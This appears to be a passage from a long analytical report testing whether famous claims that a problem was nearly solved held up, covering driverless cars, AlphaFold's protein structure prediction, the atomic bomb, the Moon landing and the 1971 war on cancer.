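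Waymo's staff have published the method and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals, but a company's account of its own safety needs an outside check. The best so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of crashes that companies reported to the government between 2021 and 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

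The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, and an increase of 4 per cent in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes fell by 81 per cent overall, close to Waymo's own figure. The check isn't wholly independent, because only Waymo knows how many miles its cars drove. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates.

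The safety record depends on several restrictions. The cars keep to roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The published comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Waymo took its cars off motorways for more than two months in 2026 and put them back at the end of July. The comparison also includes little or no driving in snow, though Denver's first winter of public service may change that.

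The software can also send a question to a human agent when a situation is confusing, and the agent supplies information while the software keeps driving. In California this happened about 4 times per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly once every 200 miles. Remote help makes rare events such as the duck much less of a problem, because the software only has to detect that it can't handle the situation and stop somewhere safe until someone answers. That is still difficult, as the Cruise crash showed, but it is easier than the goal Musk described.

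### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising in each car. By August 2026 the Austin cars appeared to be running without supervisors (Bonk 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September the company announced its first million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By mid-November the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, but Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had human supervisors (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*).

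A million miles is too few to judge how safe these cars are. At the human rate Waymo uses for comparison, drivers would cause 0.2 serious crashes over that distance, so having none would be almost no evidence of safety. In 2015 Musk was talking about cars that people would own, and those are further behind. In October 2026 Tesla hoped to deliver the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to private buyers by the end of the year, but Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, pointed out that buyers would not be able to use it yet.

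### Whether science remained in 2015

Some of the history suggests that the science was done by 2015 and that the next decade went into testing and refinement. Researchers had combined lidar, detailed maps and statistical methods for handling noisy sensor data by 2007, when six teams finished a race that the Pentagon's research agency held in a mock town. In October 2015 Google sent Steve Mahan, who is blind, through Austin alone in a car with no steering wheel. Neural networks that learned to recognise objects were also well known. At the conference where Musk first called driving nearly solved, Nvidia was selling a computer for training them, arguing that nobody could prepare the existing systems for every situation (DV Hardware's *NVIDIA DRIVE PX is a $10k development platform for self-driving cars*).

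But the cars of 2015 needed improvement as well as validation. Waymo opened its service in 2020 without waiting for statistical proof. By then it had driven roughly 20 million miles, nearly all with a person ready to take over, far short of the 275 million needed to draw firm conclusions about deaths. If the 2015 cars had been good enough, Google could have started the service then and collected the evidence as it went, but it spent five more years improving them.

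The case that this improvement was partly scientific rests on learned driving models. In 2015 neural networks mostly helped cars recognise things, while engineers wrote many of the rules for predicting traffic and choosing a path. Later systems learned much more of both tasks from recordings of people driving. Machine translation made a similar move from handwritten rules to learned systems. Tesla stopped using its supplier's vision system in 2016, began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and replaced most of its handwritten driving code with a neural network in 2024. It therefore discarded many of the parts that Musk thought needed only refining.

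In 2018 Mayank Bansal and colleagues at Waymo trained a network on 30 million examples of human driving and found that imitation alone was not enough to make it drive well. A small steering error puts the car somewhere a careful human driver would seldom be, so the examples contain little about how to recover, and the errors grow. When the researchers added artificial examples in which the car had drifted or crashed, the network drove much better.

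Neither the idea nor the remedy was entirely new, though. In the late 1980s, Pomerleau trained a network to steer by watching a person, and he dealt with the same problem by shifting the camera images to make the van appear off course. The attention mechanism that many newer driving models use dates from 2014. After 2015, researchers mainly learned that much larger networks with far more data could predict real traffic well. That was a finding, but it is less clear than in translation that the builders needed it. A test of Waymo's current service using only the methods of 2015 would come closest to settling the question, but Waymo has not published one.

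On balance, the diagnosis scores "held for a narrower target". Companies have built cars that drive themselves in chosen cities, with human help on call, and most of the principles they used were known in 2015. IIHS notes that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions. Anyone who thinks the learned models were indispensable and their success was a discovery would score the diagnosis "failed because science remained". This is a closer call than the genome project, which reached its narrower target with a method from 1977.

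The timetables are easier to judge. Musk missed both of his deadlines, December 2017 and mid-2018. Slow regulators don't excuse him, because he promised only that the technology would be ready and allowed separately for the time approval would take. Urmson missed his deadline too. His son is now in his twenties, and nobody can yet buy a car that makes a driving licence unnecessary.

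## Protein folding: the announcement of 2020

In November 2020 John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, made a claim about protein folding similar to Musk's claim that driving was nearly solved. Musk had made his before any car had driven far enough to show it, but Moult was reporting the result of a test he had helped run every two years since 1994. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind, had just done far better on that test than any earlier entrant.

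### Sequence, structure and folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. A cell's genes specify their order, called the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a particular compact shape, the native structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can measure a structure with X-rays, magnetic resonance or electron microscopes, but this often takes months or years. Reading a sequence is quick and cheap, so they have long wanted to calculate the structure from it.

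Work by Christian Anfinsen in the late 1950s suggested that they could. He unfolded an enzyme called ribonuclease in a test tube, and it refolded by itself when he restored normal conditions. Anfinsen proposed that the native structure is the one with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable arrangement of the chain in its surroundings, and that the sequence determines this structure. *The Protein Folding Problem* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2008) mentions a few exceptions, including insulin, but the rule holds for most proteins that biologists have studied in this way.

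In 1968 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein has too many possible shapes to find its folded one by random search. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet real proteins fold in microseconds to seconds. The usual explanation is that partly folded shapes tend to be more stable than unfolded ones, so the chain moves toward lower energy instead of searching at random. If each amino acid could settle separately and then stay put, 300 tries would be enough, but real amino acids affect each other, which makes the calculation much harder.

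Dill and colleagues separate three problems that share the name "protein folding":

- Prediction: what structure will a given sequence take?
- The folding code: what balance of forces makes the sequence take that structure and no other?
- The folding process: what route does the chain follow, and why is it so fast?

Solving the first problem doesn't require solving the other two. A program could predict every structure correctly from patterns in known ones, without calculating any forces or following the chain as it moves.

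### A blind test and its score

Moult's test is called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure, or have determined it but not yet published it, give the organisers the protein's sequence. Teams have about three weeks to submit a prediction, or 72 hours if their program runs without human help. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

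CASP entrants can't tune their programs to the answers, because nobody has published them, and entrants don't choose the proteins or the scoring. Microsoft's 2018 translation test was not independent in this way, because the company ran it itself. Repeating CASP every two years also lets observers see when progress has stopped.

Its best-known score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and checks how far each amino acid is from where it should be. It then averages the percentages that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart. Suppose that ten amino acids are off by 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.5, 3.4, 5.0, 7.1 and 12.0 ångströms:

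| Cutoff | Amino acids within it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ångström | 3 | 30 |
| 2 ångströms | 5 | 50 |
| 4 ångströms | 7 | 70 |
| 8 ångströms | 9 | 90 |

The GDT is the average of the last column, 60. (The real program shifts the chain for each cutoff to bring as many amino acids as it can within that distance.) The last amino acid lowers the score by ten points whether it is off by 12 ångströms or 120, so one stray loop can't ruin the score of an otherwise good prediction. Above 50, the overall fold is usually right. A score of about 90 is close to the best anyone can expect, because the measured structures contain errors too.

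### Optimism before 2020

Around 2005, David Baker of the University of Washington had a method for predicting protein structures that worked on some proteins of fewer than 85 amino acids. It built many candidate structures and picked the one with the lowest calculated energy. "It's not a conceptual problem with larger proteins," he told Chemical & Engineering News. He thought that more computing power, "and maybe better algorithms", should make it possible to predict their structures too.

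According to UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Predicting protein shape* (2008), the journal Science ran an article on protein folding in August 2008 titled "Problem Solved* (*sort of)". The title had some basis, since Dill and colleagues reported that programs could by then often predict small proteins to within 2 to 6 ångströms, which had seemed impossible thirty years earlier. But they still listed large proteins, new folds, proteins embedded in membranes and contacts between proteins as unsolved.

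Many researchers expected that reaching atomic accuracy would require calculating the forces between atoms, and in 2008 CASP added a category for refining rough models based on that assumption. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, concluded from the 2020 results that the assumption was apparently wrong.

The methods that succeeded used evidence from evolution instead. Related proteins in different species have somewhat different sequences but nearly the same structure. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other. Pairs that change together therefore probably touch, and a program can work out the protein's shape from enough of these pairs.

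Researchers suggested this in 1994, but for years it worked badly. From 2000 to 2014, only about 20 per cent of the contacts that programs predicted most confidently between distant parts of a chain were correct. The databases of sequences grew enormously in that time, but the extra data barely helped until researchers found better ways to use it. One reason for the errors is that if part A touches part B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together without touching. Statistics that separated direct links from indirect ones raised the share of correct predictions to nearly 50 per cent in 2016, and neural networks raised it to about 70 per cent in 2018.

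### AlphaFold 2's results

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence, usually with a set of related sequences, and predicts the coordinates of its atoms along with an estimate of their error. It uses attention, a mechanism that Bahdanau and his colleagues devised for machine translation, to weigh which amino acids and which related sequences are relevant to each other. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories had been adding measured structures since 1971.

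An earlier version of AlphaFold won CASP in 2018, when the best predictions scored a little over 60 on the hardest proteins, which have no detectable resemblance to a known structure. In 2020 the best predictions scored about 85 on the hardest proteins, and the score on the easiest rose from about 90 to about 95. The best prediction scored above 90 for roughly two-thirds of the 96 targets in 2020, and for about 30 per cent of the hardest group. These figures use the best prediction for each target from any team, but other teams beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

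Some of the remaining disagreement between the predictions and the experimental structures may have come from experimental error, because the hardest targets also tended to have the poorest measurements. Experimenters used the predictions to finish three difficult crystal structures, which is good evidence that the scores reflected usefulness outside the contest.

"In some sense the problem is solved," Moult said in Nature's *‘It will change everything’*. A CASP press release the same day quoted his fellow organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych calling it "largely solved for single proteins". In 2021 the organisers limited the claim further, to single proteins that are "ordered", meaning that they settle into a definite shape. Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022) also called prediction solved in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*, and treated disordered proteins as a new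 frontier.

Critics objected that AlphaFold 2 relied on the sequences of related proteins in other species, which a real chain does not need in order to fold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that AlphaFold 2's accuracy on the hardest targets did not fall when few related sequences were available. That is a fair answer for most proteins, though in DeepMind's own larger test, accuracy fell somewhat when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences.

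### What prediction still can't do

CASP has since added harder problems. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report how teams did in the 2024 round, CASP16:

| Problem | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | For most, about as close to the measured structure as experimental error allows |
| Complexes of several proteins | Contacts between the parts scored about 0.8 out of 1 |
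| Proteins with several distinct shapes | An accurate, previously unknown shape for one of ten targets |
| Small molecules, such as drugs, bound to proteins | AlphaFold 3 placed about half within roughly 1 ångström |
| RNA, a chemical relative of DNA | Nearly always poor unless a similar structure was known |

Predictions for single proteins improved very little after 2020 because there was little room left for improvement. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that teams had not missed a single fold. The weaker predictions were mostly for parts of large proteins. Of the 21 targets on which nobody reached a score of 90, only three came from proteins of fewer than 500 amino acids.

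Predictions of protein complexes improved enormously in 2022, when teams applied AlphaFold's methods to them, but improved less afterwards. Antibodies attached to their targets are still difficult to predict, probably because the two proteins did not evolve together and so left no record of paired changes. Even the best team scored poorly on three of eight such complexes. A shortage of data may explain the failure with RNA. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, and its whole collection contains nearly 250,000 structures.

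For a disordered protein, a useful prediction would instead give the range of shapes the chain takes and how much time it spends in each. CASP16 tested this kind of prediction on a flexible link of six amino acids, and none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement.

For the 2026 round, CASP (2026) described the previous results as suggesting a "performance plateau" and concentrated on the weak areas, including antibodies, RNA, moving proteins and proteins with few known relatives. On 30 November, Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a story for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories. The team's program, which generates candidate structures with several prediction engines and picks among them, led on single proteins and on complexes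 involving antibodies. But a first place doesn't show how close the predictions came to the experimental structures, so it's unclear whether the plateau has ended.

### Predicting a structure and explaining it

AlphaFold 2 gets many structures right for reasons that have little to do with physics as biologists understand it. In 2020 it correctly placed the amino acids that surround zinc atoms in two proteins, although its calculation did not include the zinc, which helps hold those amino acids in position. The program had evidently learned what such sites look like, which is enough to predict them but does not explain what holds them together.

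*How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) says that nearly seven decades of research have not produced general rules for how a sequence attains its structure. It contrasts proteins with RNA, whose units pair by simple rules. Most of RNA's folding energy comes from these local pairings, so researchers can work out the pairs first and then how the paired sections pack together. In proteins, the stability of each small section depends heavily on the rest of the molecule, so the problem can't be split up in the same way.

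Researchers understand RNA folding better than protein folding but, judging by the CASP results, predict RNA's full structure much less accurately. Either prediction or explanation can therefore advance further than the other, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

Researchers also disagree about how proteins fold. In the funnel model, a chain can start folding almost anywhere and reach the native structure by many routes, all of which lower its energy. In the foldon model, units of about 20 to 30 amino acids fold in a fixed order. Researchers tested the foldon model on the protein cytochrome c by tracking its hydrogen atoms, which swap less readily with hydrogen in the surrounding water once the chain has folded. The same units formed in the same order every time, which supports the foldon model, but researchers have examined only a few proteins this way.

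Kryshtafovych and colleagues argued in 2021 that solving Levinthal's puzzle never required a special folding route. Biochemists have designed many new proteins that fold without a designed path. *Emergence* (2025) reports a recent argument that science has largely explained folding, at least qualitatively. This may well be right about how folding can be fast in general, but it doesn't explain which route a particular protein takes or where a mutation disrupts it.

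Those details matter in medicine, because misfolded proteins are involved in Alzheimer's and other diseases. AlphaFold 2 often gives nearly the same structure for a protein with one amino acid changed, even if the change would stop the real chain from folding. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues, 2026) calls for laboratories to record how proteins fold over time and share the data, as they did with finished structures. It lists the effects of mutations and the work of chaperones, proteins that help others to fold, among the open questions. Geneticists were in a similar position when they had the whole genome but did not know what many of its genes did.

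### Whether it belongs with the other claims

Moult's claim about prediction counts as "held". The target was to predict the structures of single, ordered proteins, and later blind tests confirmed that programs had reached it. If "solved" also covered the folding code and the folding process, the claim would count as "failed because science remained", since specialists can identify what they still don't know about both. But Moult limited his statement from the start and did not promise an explanation. He gave no timetable because the work he described was finished.

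For the same reason, Moult's statement does not belong in a reference class of forecasts. Congress in 1980 and Musk in 2015 predicted that something would work once people had built it, whereas Moult reported that something had already worked. Counting announcements made after a successful test would make forecasters look more reliable than they are. Microsoft's 2018 claim also followed a test but did not hold for whole articles, so a claim made after a test can still be wrong if the test is poor.

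CASP has limits too. It can use only proteins whose structures somebody can measure, which excludes most disordered ones. It is also less independent of DeepMind than it could be, since John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, now sits on its scientific advisory board. However, assessors may not compete in the parts of the contest they judge.

Baker's remark of about 2005 is a better candidate for the reference class, because he was talking about proteins whose structures nobody could yet predict. The remark narrowly scores "failed because science remained". Larger proteins became predictable through new ways of reading the evolutionary record and through neural networks that used attention, which nobody had invented in 2005. In his favour, Baker allowed for better algorithms. *The protein-folding problem, 50 years on* (2012) also reports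 that simulations of physical forces had by then folded a few small proteins accurately. With unlimited computing power, the physics of 2005 might have been enough for larger ones. A reader who gives much weight to that possibility could score his claim "unresolved".

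## The atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the war on cancer

Baker's optimism about larger proteins did not commit anyone to spending much money, but governments have sometimes spent enormous sums in the belief that the science was ready. Two of the results were the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, which are still the standard examples of what a determined country can do. President Nixon cited both in January 1971 when he asked Congress for money to find a cure for cancer.

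### The MAUD report of 1941

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump of the metal, so many neutrons escape through the surface that the reaction dies out. Above a certain mass, called the critical mass, the reaction grows until the lump blows itself apart. But only about one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the others are uranium-238, a slightly heavier form (or isotope) that behaves almost identically in chemical reactions but can't sustain an explosion.

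In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about a pound. The physicist George Thomson then assembled the MAUD Committee to find out whether Britain could build a bomb. In July 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb was "practicable" and likely to be decisive in the war (MAUD Committee, 1941). Its members wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief".

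The committee proposed to turn the uranium into a gas and pass it repeatedly through very fine gauze, which lets the lighter molecules through slightly more often. A gun would then fire two pieces of uranium-235 together to form more than a critical mass. The committee called the principle of the separation method "certain" and thought applying it did not look "unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering".

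This is a very clear claim that only engineering remained. The goal was a bomb containing about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235, with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. Under the timetable, enough material for the first bomb would be ready by the end of 1943, provided that no major and "entirely unforeseen" difficulty arose. The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because less than a critical mass will not explode.

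Many of its numbers were wrong. Reed (2017), in *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, gives a simple formula for the radius of a critical sphere:

R = π × √( a × b / (3(ν − 1)) )

Here a is the average distance a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus, b is the average distance before it either splits a nucleus or bounces off one, and ν is the number of neutrons each fission releases. With modern values of 17 cm, 3.5 cm and 2.6, the formula gives a radius of about 11 cm and a mass of about 106 kilograms. The formula is too crude at the surface of the sphere, and the correct mass is 52 kilograms. Since mass grows as the cube of the radius, small errors in the radius become large errors in the mass. Frisch and Peierls's estimate was about a hundred times too low. An American calculation in April 1943 gave 200 kilograms, about four times too high.

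Correcting these estimates took better measurements and a more careful calculation, but no new theory. The separation plant caused more trouble, because the committee had assumed it could use existing gauzes, and American engineers spent years developing a barrier that worked. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American programme, the British had dismissed several other methods, including electromagnetic separation and thermal diffusion. The Americans used both of these, along with the gauze method, to make the uranium for the first bomb. The committee expected a plant to cost £5 million, or about $20 million at the time, but the American factories for uranium and plutonium cost close to $2 billion.

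The uranium was ready in July 1945, and on 6 August the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima. The bomb used a gun mechanism, as the committee had proposed, and contained about 60 kilograms of uranium. Its builders were so sure of the design that they had never tested a complete bomb.

### The plutonium surprise of 1944

The Americans also pursued a second explosive, plutonium-239, which they could make from uranium-238 in a reactor. The British committee had dismissed this route too. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, separating them chemically is much easier than separating two isotopes of uranium.

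In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave a series of lectures to scientists arriving at the new weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The notes became the laboratory's first technical report, the Los Alamos Primer. Serber told the scientists that their object was "a practical military weapon", and explained what was known and what they still had to work out. Spivey (2023), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, quotes John Lestone, a present-day Los Alamos scientist, as saying "They knew it all in 1943." That comes close to claiming that the science was finished, but Serber did not say this in his lectures.

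The claim that only engineering remained overstates what physicists knew about the bomb. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's official history, says there was still "no absolute experimental confirmation" that the bomb's basic nuclear processes would work. Physicists had counted the neutrons released when slow neutrons split a nucleus, but a bomb depends on fast ones. The time between fissions might also have been longer than they assumed, and there was further doubt about plutonium, of which perhaps a millionth of a gram existed. The official historians thought it extremely unlikely that any of this would rule out a bomb, and none of it did.

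The main problem was plutonium-240, an isotope that forms in a reactor when some plutonium-239 nuclei absorb another neutron. It often splits by itself and releases neutrons. If a stray neutron starts the chain reaction while the two pieces of a gun bomb are still coming together, they melt or fly apart with only a weak explosion.

According to Reed's figures, the fastest practical gun needed about 100 microseconds to bring the pieces together, and a kilogram of plutonium-240 undergoes nearly half a million spontaneous fissions a second. Six kilograms of plutonium containing only 1 per cent plutonium-240 would therefore undergo nearly 30,000 a second, or about three while the gun was closing. The chance of no spontaneous fissions in that time is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, by the same formula that gave the unread share of the genome.

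Glenn Seaborg, who had led the discovery of plutonium, warned of this possibility around the time of Serber's lectures, but nobody had enough reactor-made plutonium to measure the effect. Los Alamos National Laboratory dates the arrival of its first sample to 5 April 1944. Emilio Segrè found plutonium-240 in it, and on 17 July the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun.

The alternative was implosion, in which explosives packed around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides. This takes a few microseconds, and if it takes five, the chance of avoiding a spontaneous fission rises to about 86 per cent. Squeezing also reduces the critical mass. Both distances in the formula above are inversely proportional to the metal's density, so the critical radius is too. Since the critical mass is density times volume, it is inversely proportional to the square of the density, so doubling the density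 cuts it to a quarter.

Seth Neddermeyer had been working on implosion in relative obscurity, and had struggled to compress anything evenly. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that much faster compression would help. But in the summer of 1944 implosion still looked like "a long shot", according to the US Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, reorganised the laboratory around implosion, with one division for the explosives and another for designing and testing the device. In August the project's military head, Leslie Groves, promised implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. The first one exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, about two weeks after that quarter ended.

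Implosion was engineering by this report's test, even though it took some of the best physicists and mathematicians alive and nobody in 1943 could have drawn the device that worked. With unlimited time and only the physics of 1943, the builders could probably have succeeded. The spontaneous fission rate of plutonium-240 was a property of a material, like the corrosion rate of steel in hot brine. Physicists had known since 1940 that uranium nuclei could split spontaneously, and Seaborg had predicted that plutonium-240 might too. The shock waves that squeezed the plutonium obeyed known laws, although shaping them was a new and very difficult skill.

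*Project Hindsight*, the Pentagon's study, also counted unexpected research in technology. By that broader standard, anyone who had promised a plutonium gun would have failed badly. The laboratory could cope with the surprise partly because it had a uranium bomb that did not depend on solving the plutonium problem.

### The advice to Kennedy

NASA decided to aim for the Moon before it had any reason to hurry. Its *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959) record a disagreement about whether astronauts should land on the Moon or only fly around it. George Low, then in charge of human spaceflight at headquarters, wanted a landing as the long-range objective, partly because it would be "easier to sell".

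Low later led a group that, on 7 February 1961, gave NASA its first full plan for a Moon landing. The group wrote that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" for safe human flight to the Moon. It expected a landing between 1968 and 1971, at a total cost of about $7 billion.

Two months later the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and President Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson for a space project the United States could win. Johnson (1961) replied on 28 April, in *Evaluation of Space Program*, that the country had greater resources than the Soviet Union but had failed to make "the necessary hard decisions" and marshal them. He thought that with a strong effort it could conceivably reach the Moon first, by 1966 or 1967. Congress reached much the same conclusion about fusion in 1980, and fusion's advocates liked to compare their programme to Apollo.

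Wernher von Braun, the agency's leading rocket engineer, wrote to Johnson the next day that America had "an excellent chance" of winning. He reasoned that a landing would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one, so neither side had much of a head start. The Soviet Union was already well ahead on easier goals, such as a small laboratory in orbit.

### Known physics and unknown conditions

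Von Braun could estimate the size of the rocket because its physics was old. Newton's laws give the path to the Moon and the speed needed to get there. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the other essential formula in 1903:

starting mass / final mass = e^(change in speed / exhaust speed)

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to leave the Earth. A kerosene engine expels its gases at about 3 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh about 42 times as much at launch as it does after burning its fuel. A hydrogen engine expels them at about 4.1 kilometres a second, which reduces the ratio to about 15. These sums leave out air resistance and the speed lost while climbing against gravity, but they show why planners wanted hydrogen for the upper stages and why they discarded empty stages during the flight. The engines were still under development in 1961 and very hard to build, but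 nobody doubted that they could work.

Low's group was much less sure about the conditions astronauts would face. It called the effects of weightlessness and radiation the two most serious questions, since the answers could change the whole design of the spacecraft. In early 1961 no American had been weightless for more than about a minute. A spacecraft returning from the Moon would hit the atmosphere with twice the energy of one returning from low orbit, and engineers had only rough estimates of the heating. At a meeting on 10 and 11 February, the Space Science Board, a group of outside scientists that advised NASA, concluded that it was "not now possible to decide" whether people could join early expeditions to the Moon and planets.

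So the confident sentence about breakthroughs was written despite real gaps in scientific knowledge. The group planned around these gaps by identifying, for each unknown, satellites, probes or test flights that should settle the question before anyone had to build the part affected. If people turned out to need artificial gravity, for example, there would still be time to redesign the spacecraft.

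JPL's *Fifty Years of Moon Dust* (2016) reports that some scientists feared a landing craft would sink out of sight in dust left by billions of years of meteorite impacts. Ranger 7 sent back 4,300 pictures before it crashed into the Moon in 1964. The Soviet Union made the first soft landing in February 1966, and Surveyor 1 followed that June. Justin Rennilson, who worked on Surveyor 1's camera, recalled that the team had put the lander's chances of success at 10 to 15 per cent. Pictures showed its feet resting on firm ground. A later Surveyor dug into the soil with a scoop.

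Two astronauts spent nearly 14 days in orbit aboard Gemini 7 in December 1965, longer than a trip to the Moon and back, and came home in good health. Apollo's planners were fortunate. Deep dust on the Moon or a dangerous reaction to weightlessness would have delayed the landing, though it's hard to see how either would have required a new principle of physics.

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, meeting the end-of-decade deadline Kennedy had set in May 1961. NASA had privately been aiming for late 1967 or early 1968. *The NASA Position*, an account of the decision, explains that the agency suggested the end of the decade to allow two more years for any problems.

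In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* (1962), Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, says he didn't want to promise 1967 in public because the first American programme to put people in orbit had taken 39 months instead of the scheduled 18 to 24. Most of that delay came from a structural fault in the rocket and a failure in a guidance system. Apollo did need the extra time, because a fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three astronauts and forced a redesign of the spacecraft.

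NASA predicted Apollo's cost less accurately than its dates. The program cost about $25 billion, more than three times what Low's group had expected. But according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, the agency's new head, James Webb, had already told Congress in April 1961 that it would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion. Kennedy therefore had a fair idea of the price when he made his promise.

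### The National Cancer Act

The Moon landing gave campaigners for cancer research an obvious comparison. In December 1969 a citizens' committee backed by the philanthropist Mary Lasker took out full-page newspaper advertisements urging Nixon to seek a cure. *Cancer Crusade*, a history of the law that followed, has a chapter on the idea of a "Moon Shot" for cancer.

Nixon took up the comparison in his State of the Union address of January 1971. The National Cancer Institute's page on the *National Cancer Act of 1971* records that he asked for an extra $100 million to begin "an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer". He said it was time to apply the same kind of concentrated effort that "split the atom and took man to ...". He signed the Act on 23 December, promising "whatever is necessary" for the "conquest" of the disease. People remember this as the war on cancer, but PBS's *If Cancer's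 Not a War, What Is It?* (2011) points out that he didn't use the word "war" at the signing.

Nixon did not say in the address that scientists already knew enough to cure cancer, and he gave no date for a cure. But comparing the search for one to the bomb and the Moon landing makes sense only if the main things missing were money and organisation. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, did not think they were. Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* quotes him comparing the effort to trying to reach the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity".

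Other supporters of the Act were careful about what they promised. Two weeks before the signing, Benno Schmidt, who had led the expert panel advising the Senate on cancer, called for the best possible programme "without arousing false hopes or false expectations", according to The Cancer Letter's *Cancer reflects on progress*.

Spiegelman was largely right. The optimism had some basis, because in 1971 surgeons could remove many tumours and combinations of drugs had begun to cure some childhood leukaemias and lymphomas. But biologists did not know what made a normal cell cancerous. In 1976 Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues showed that a gene that a virus uses to cause tumours in chickens had come from the birds' own healthy cells. Researchers soon found related genes in people, and damage to these genes can start a cancer. Craig Thompson, then head of the Memorial Sloan Kettering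 cancer centre in New York, said in the centre's *Mission Possible?* that nobody would have expected such a discovery within ten years of the Act.

Some of the best later treatments depended on discoveries like this one. Imatinib, which American regulators approved in 2001, blocks the protein made by a damaged gene in one kind of leukaemia. It has turned a usually fatal disease into one that most patients live with for many years. The vaccine against cervical cancer followed the discovery in the 1980s that certain viruses cause the disease. No planner in 1971 could have scheduled either, because nobody knew about the gene or the viruses involved.

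The money was still well spent. It paid for much basic research as well as the treatment programmes. The Act also greatly strengthened the National Cancer Institute and created a network of cancer centres, which had grown to 69 by 2016 (Fred Hutch, *Nixon's War on Cancer*, 2016).

Twenty years after signing the Act, Nixon said in a statement kept by the Cancer History Project that cancer killed more Americans each year than the whole of the Second World War had. That count exaggerates the failure, because the population had grown and aged. Adjusted for age, the American death rate from cancer has fallen since the early 1990s because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. This is a real achievement, but far short of the cure Nixon had asked for.

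Confident forecasts continued. In 2015 Gary Gilliland, president of the Fred Hutch cancer centre in Seattle, said it was "actually plausible" that there would be curative therapies for most if not all human cancers within ten years. Those ten years ended in 2025, and doctors still can't cure most cancers that have spread through the body.

### What each programme knew when it began

| Programme | Known at the start | Main unknowns | Diagnosis | Timetable |
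|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb, 1941 | How a chain reaction works, and a method of separating uranium-235 | The critical mass, and how to build the separation plant | Held | Missed |
| Moon landing, 1961 | The laws of motion and how rockets work | Weightlessness, radiation, re-entry heating and the Moon's surface | Held | Met |
| Cure for cancer, 1971 | Treatments that worked against some cancers | What makes a cell cancerous | Failed because science remained | None given |

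The MAUD Committee's date was about a year and a half too early. The committee made an exception for unforeseen difficulties, but that would excuse almost any delay, so the timetable can still be judged. Its warning that a late start would delay the finish by the same amount is a better excuse, since the American army took over the project only in August 1942, about a year after the report. Even counting from then, the uranium was roughly six months late.

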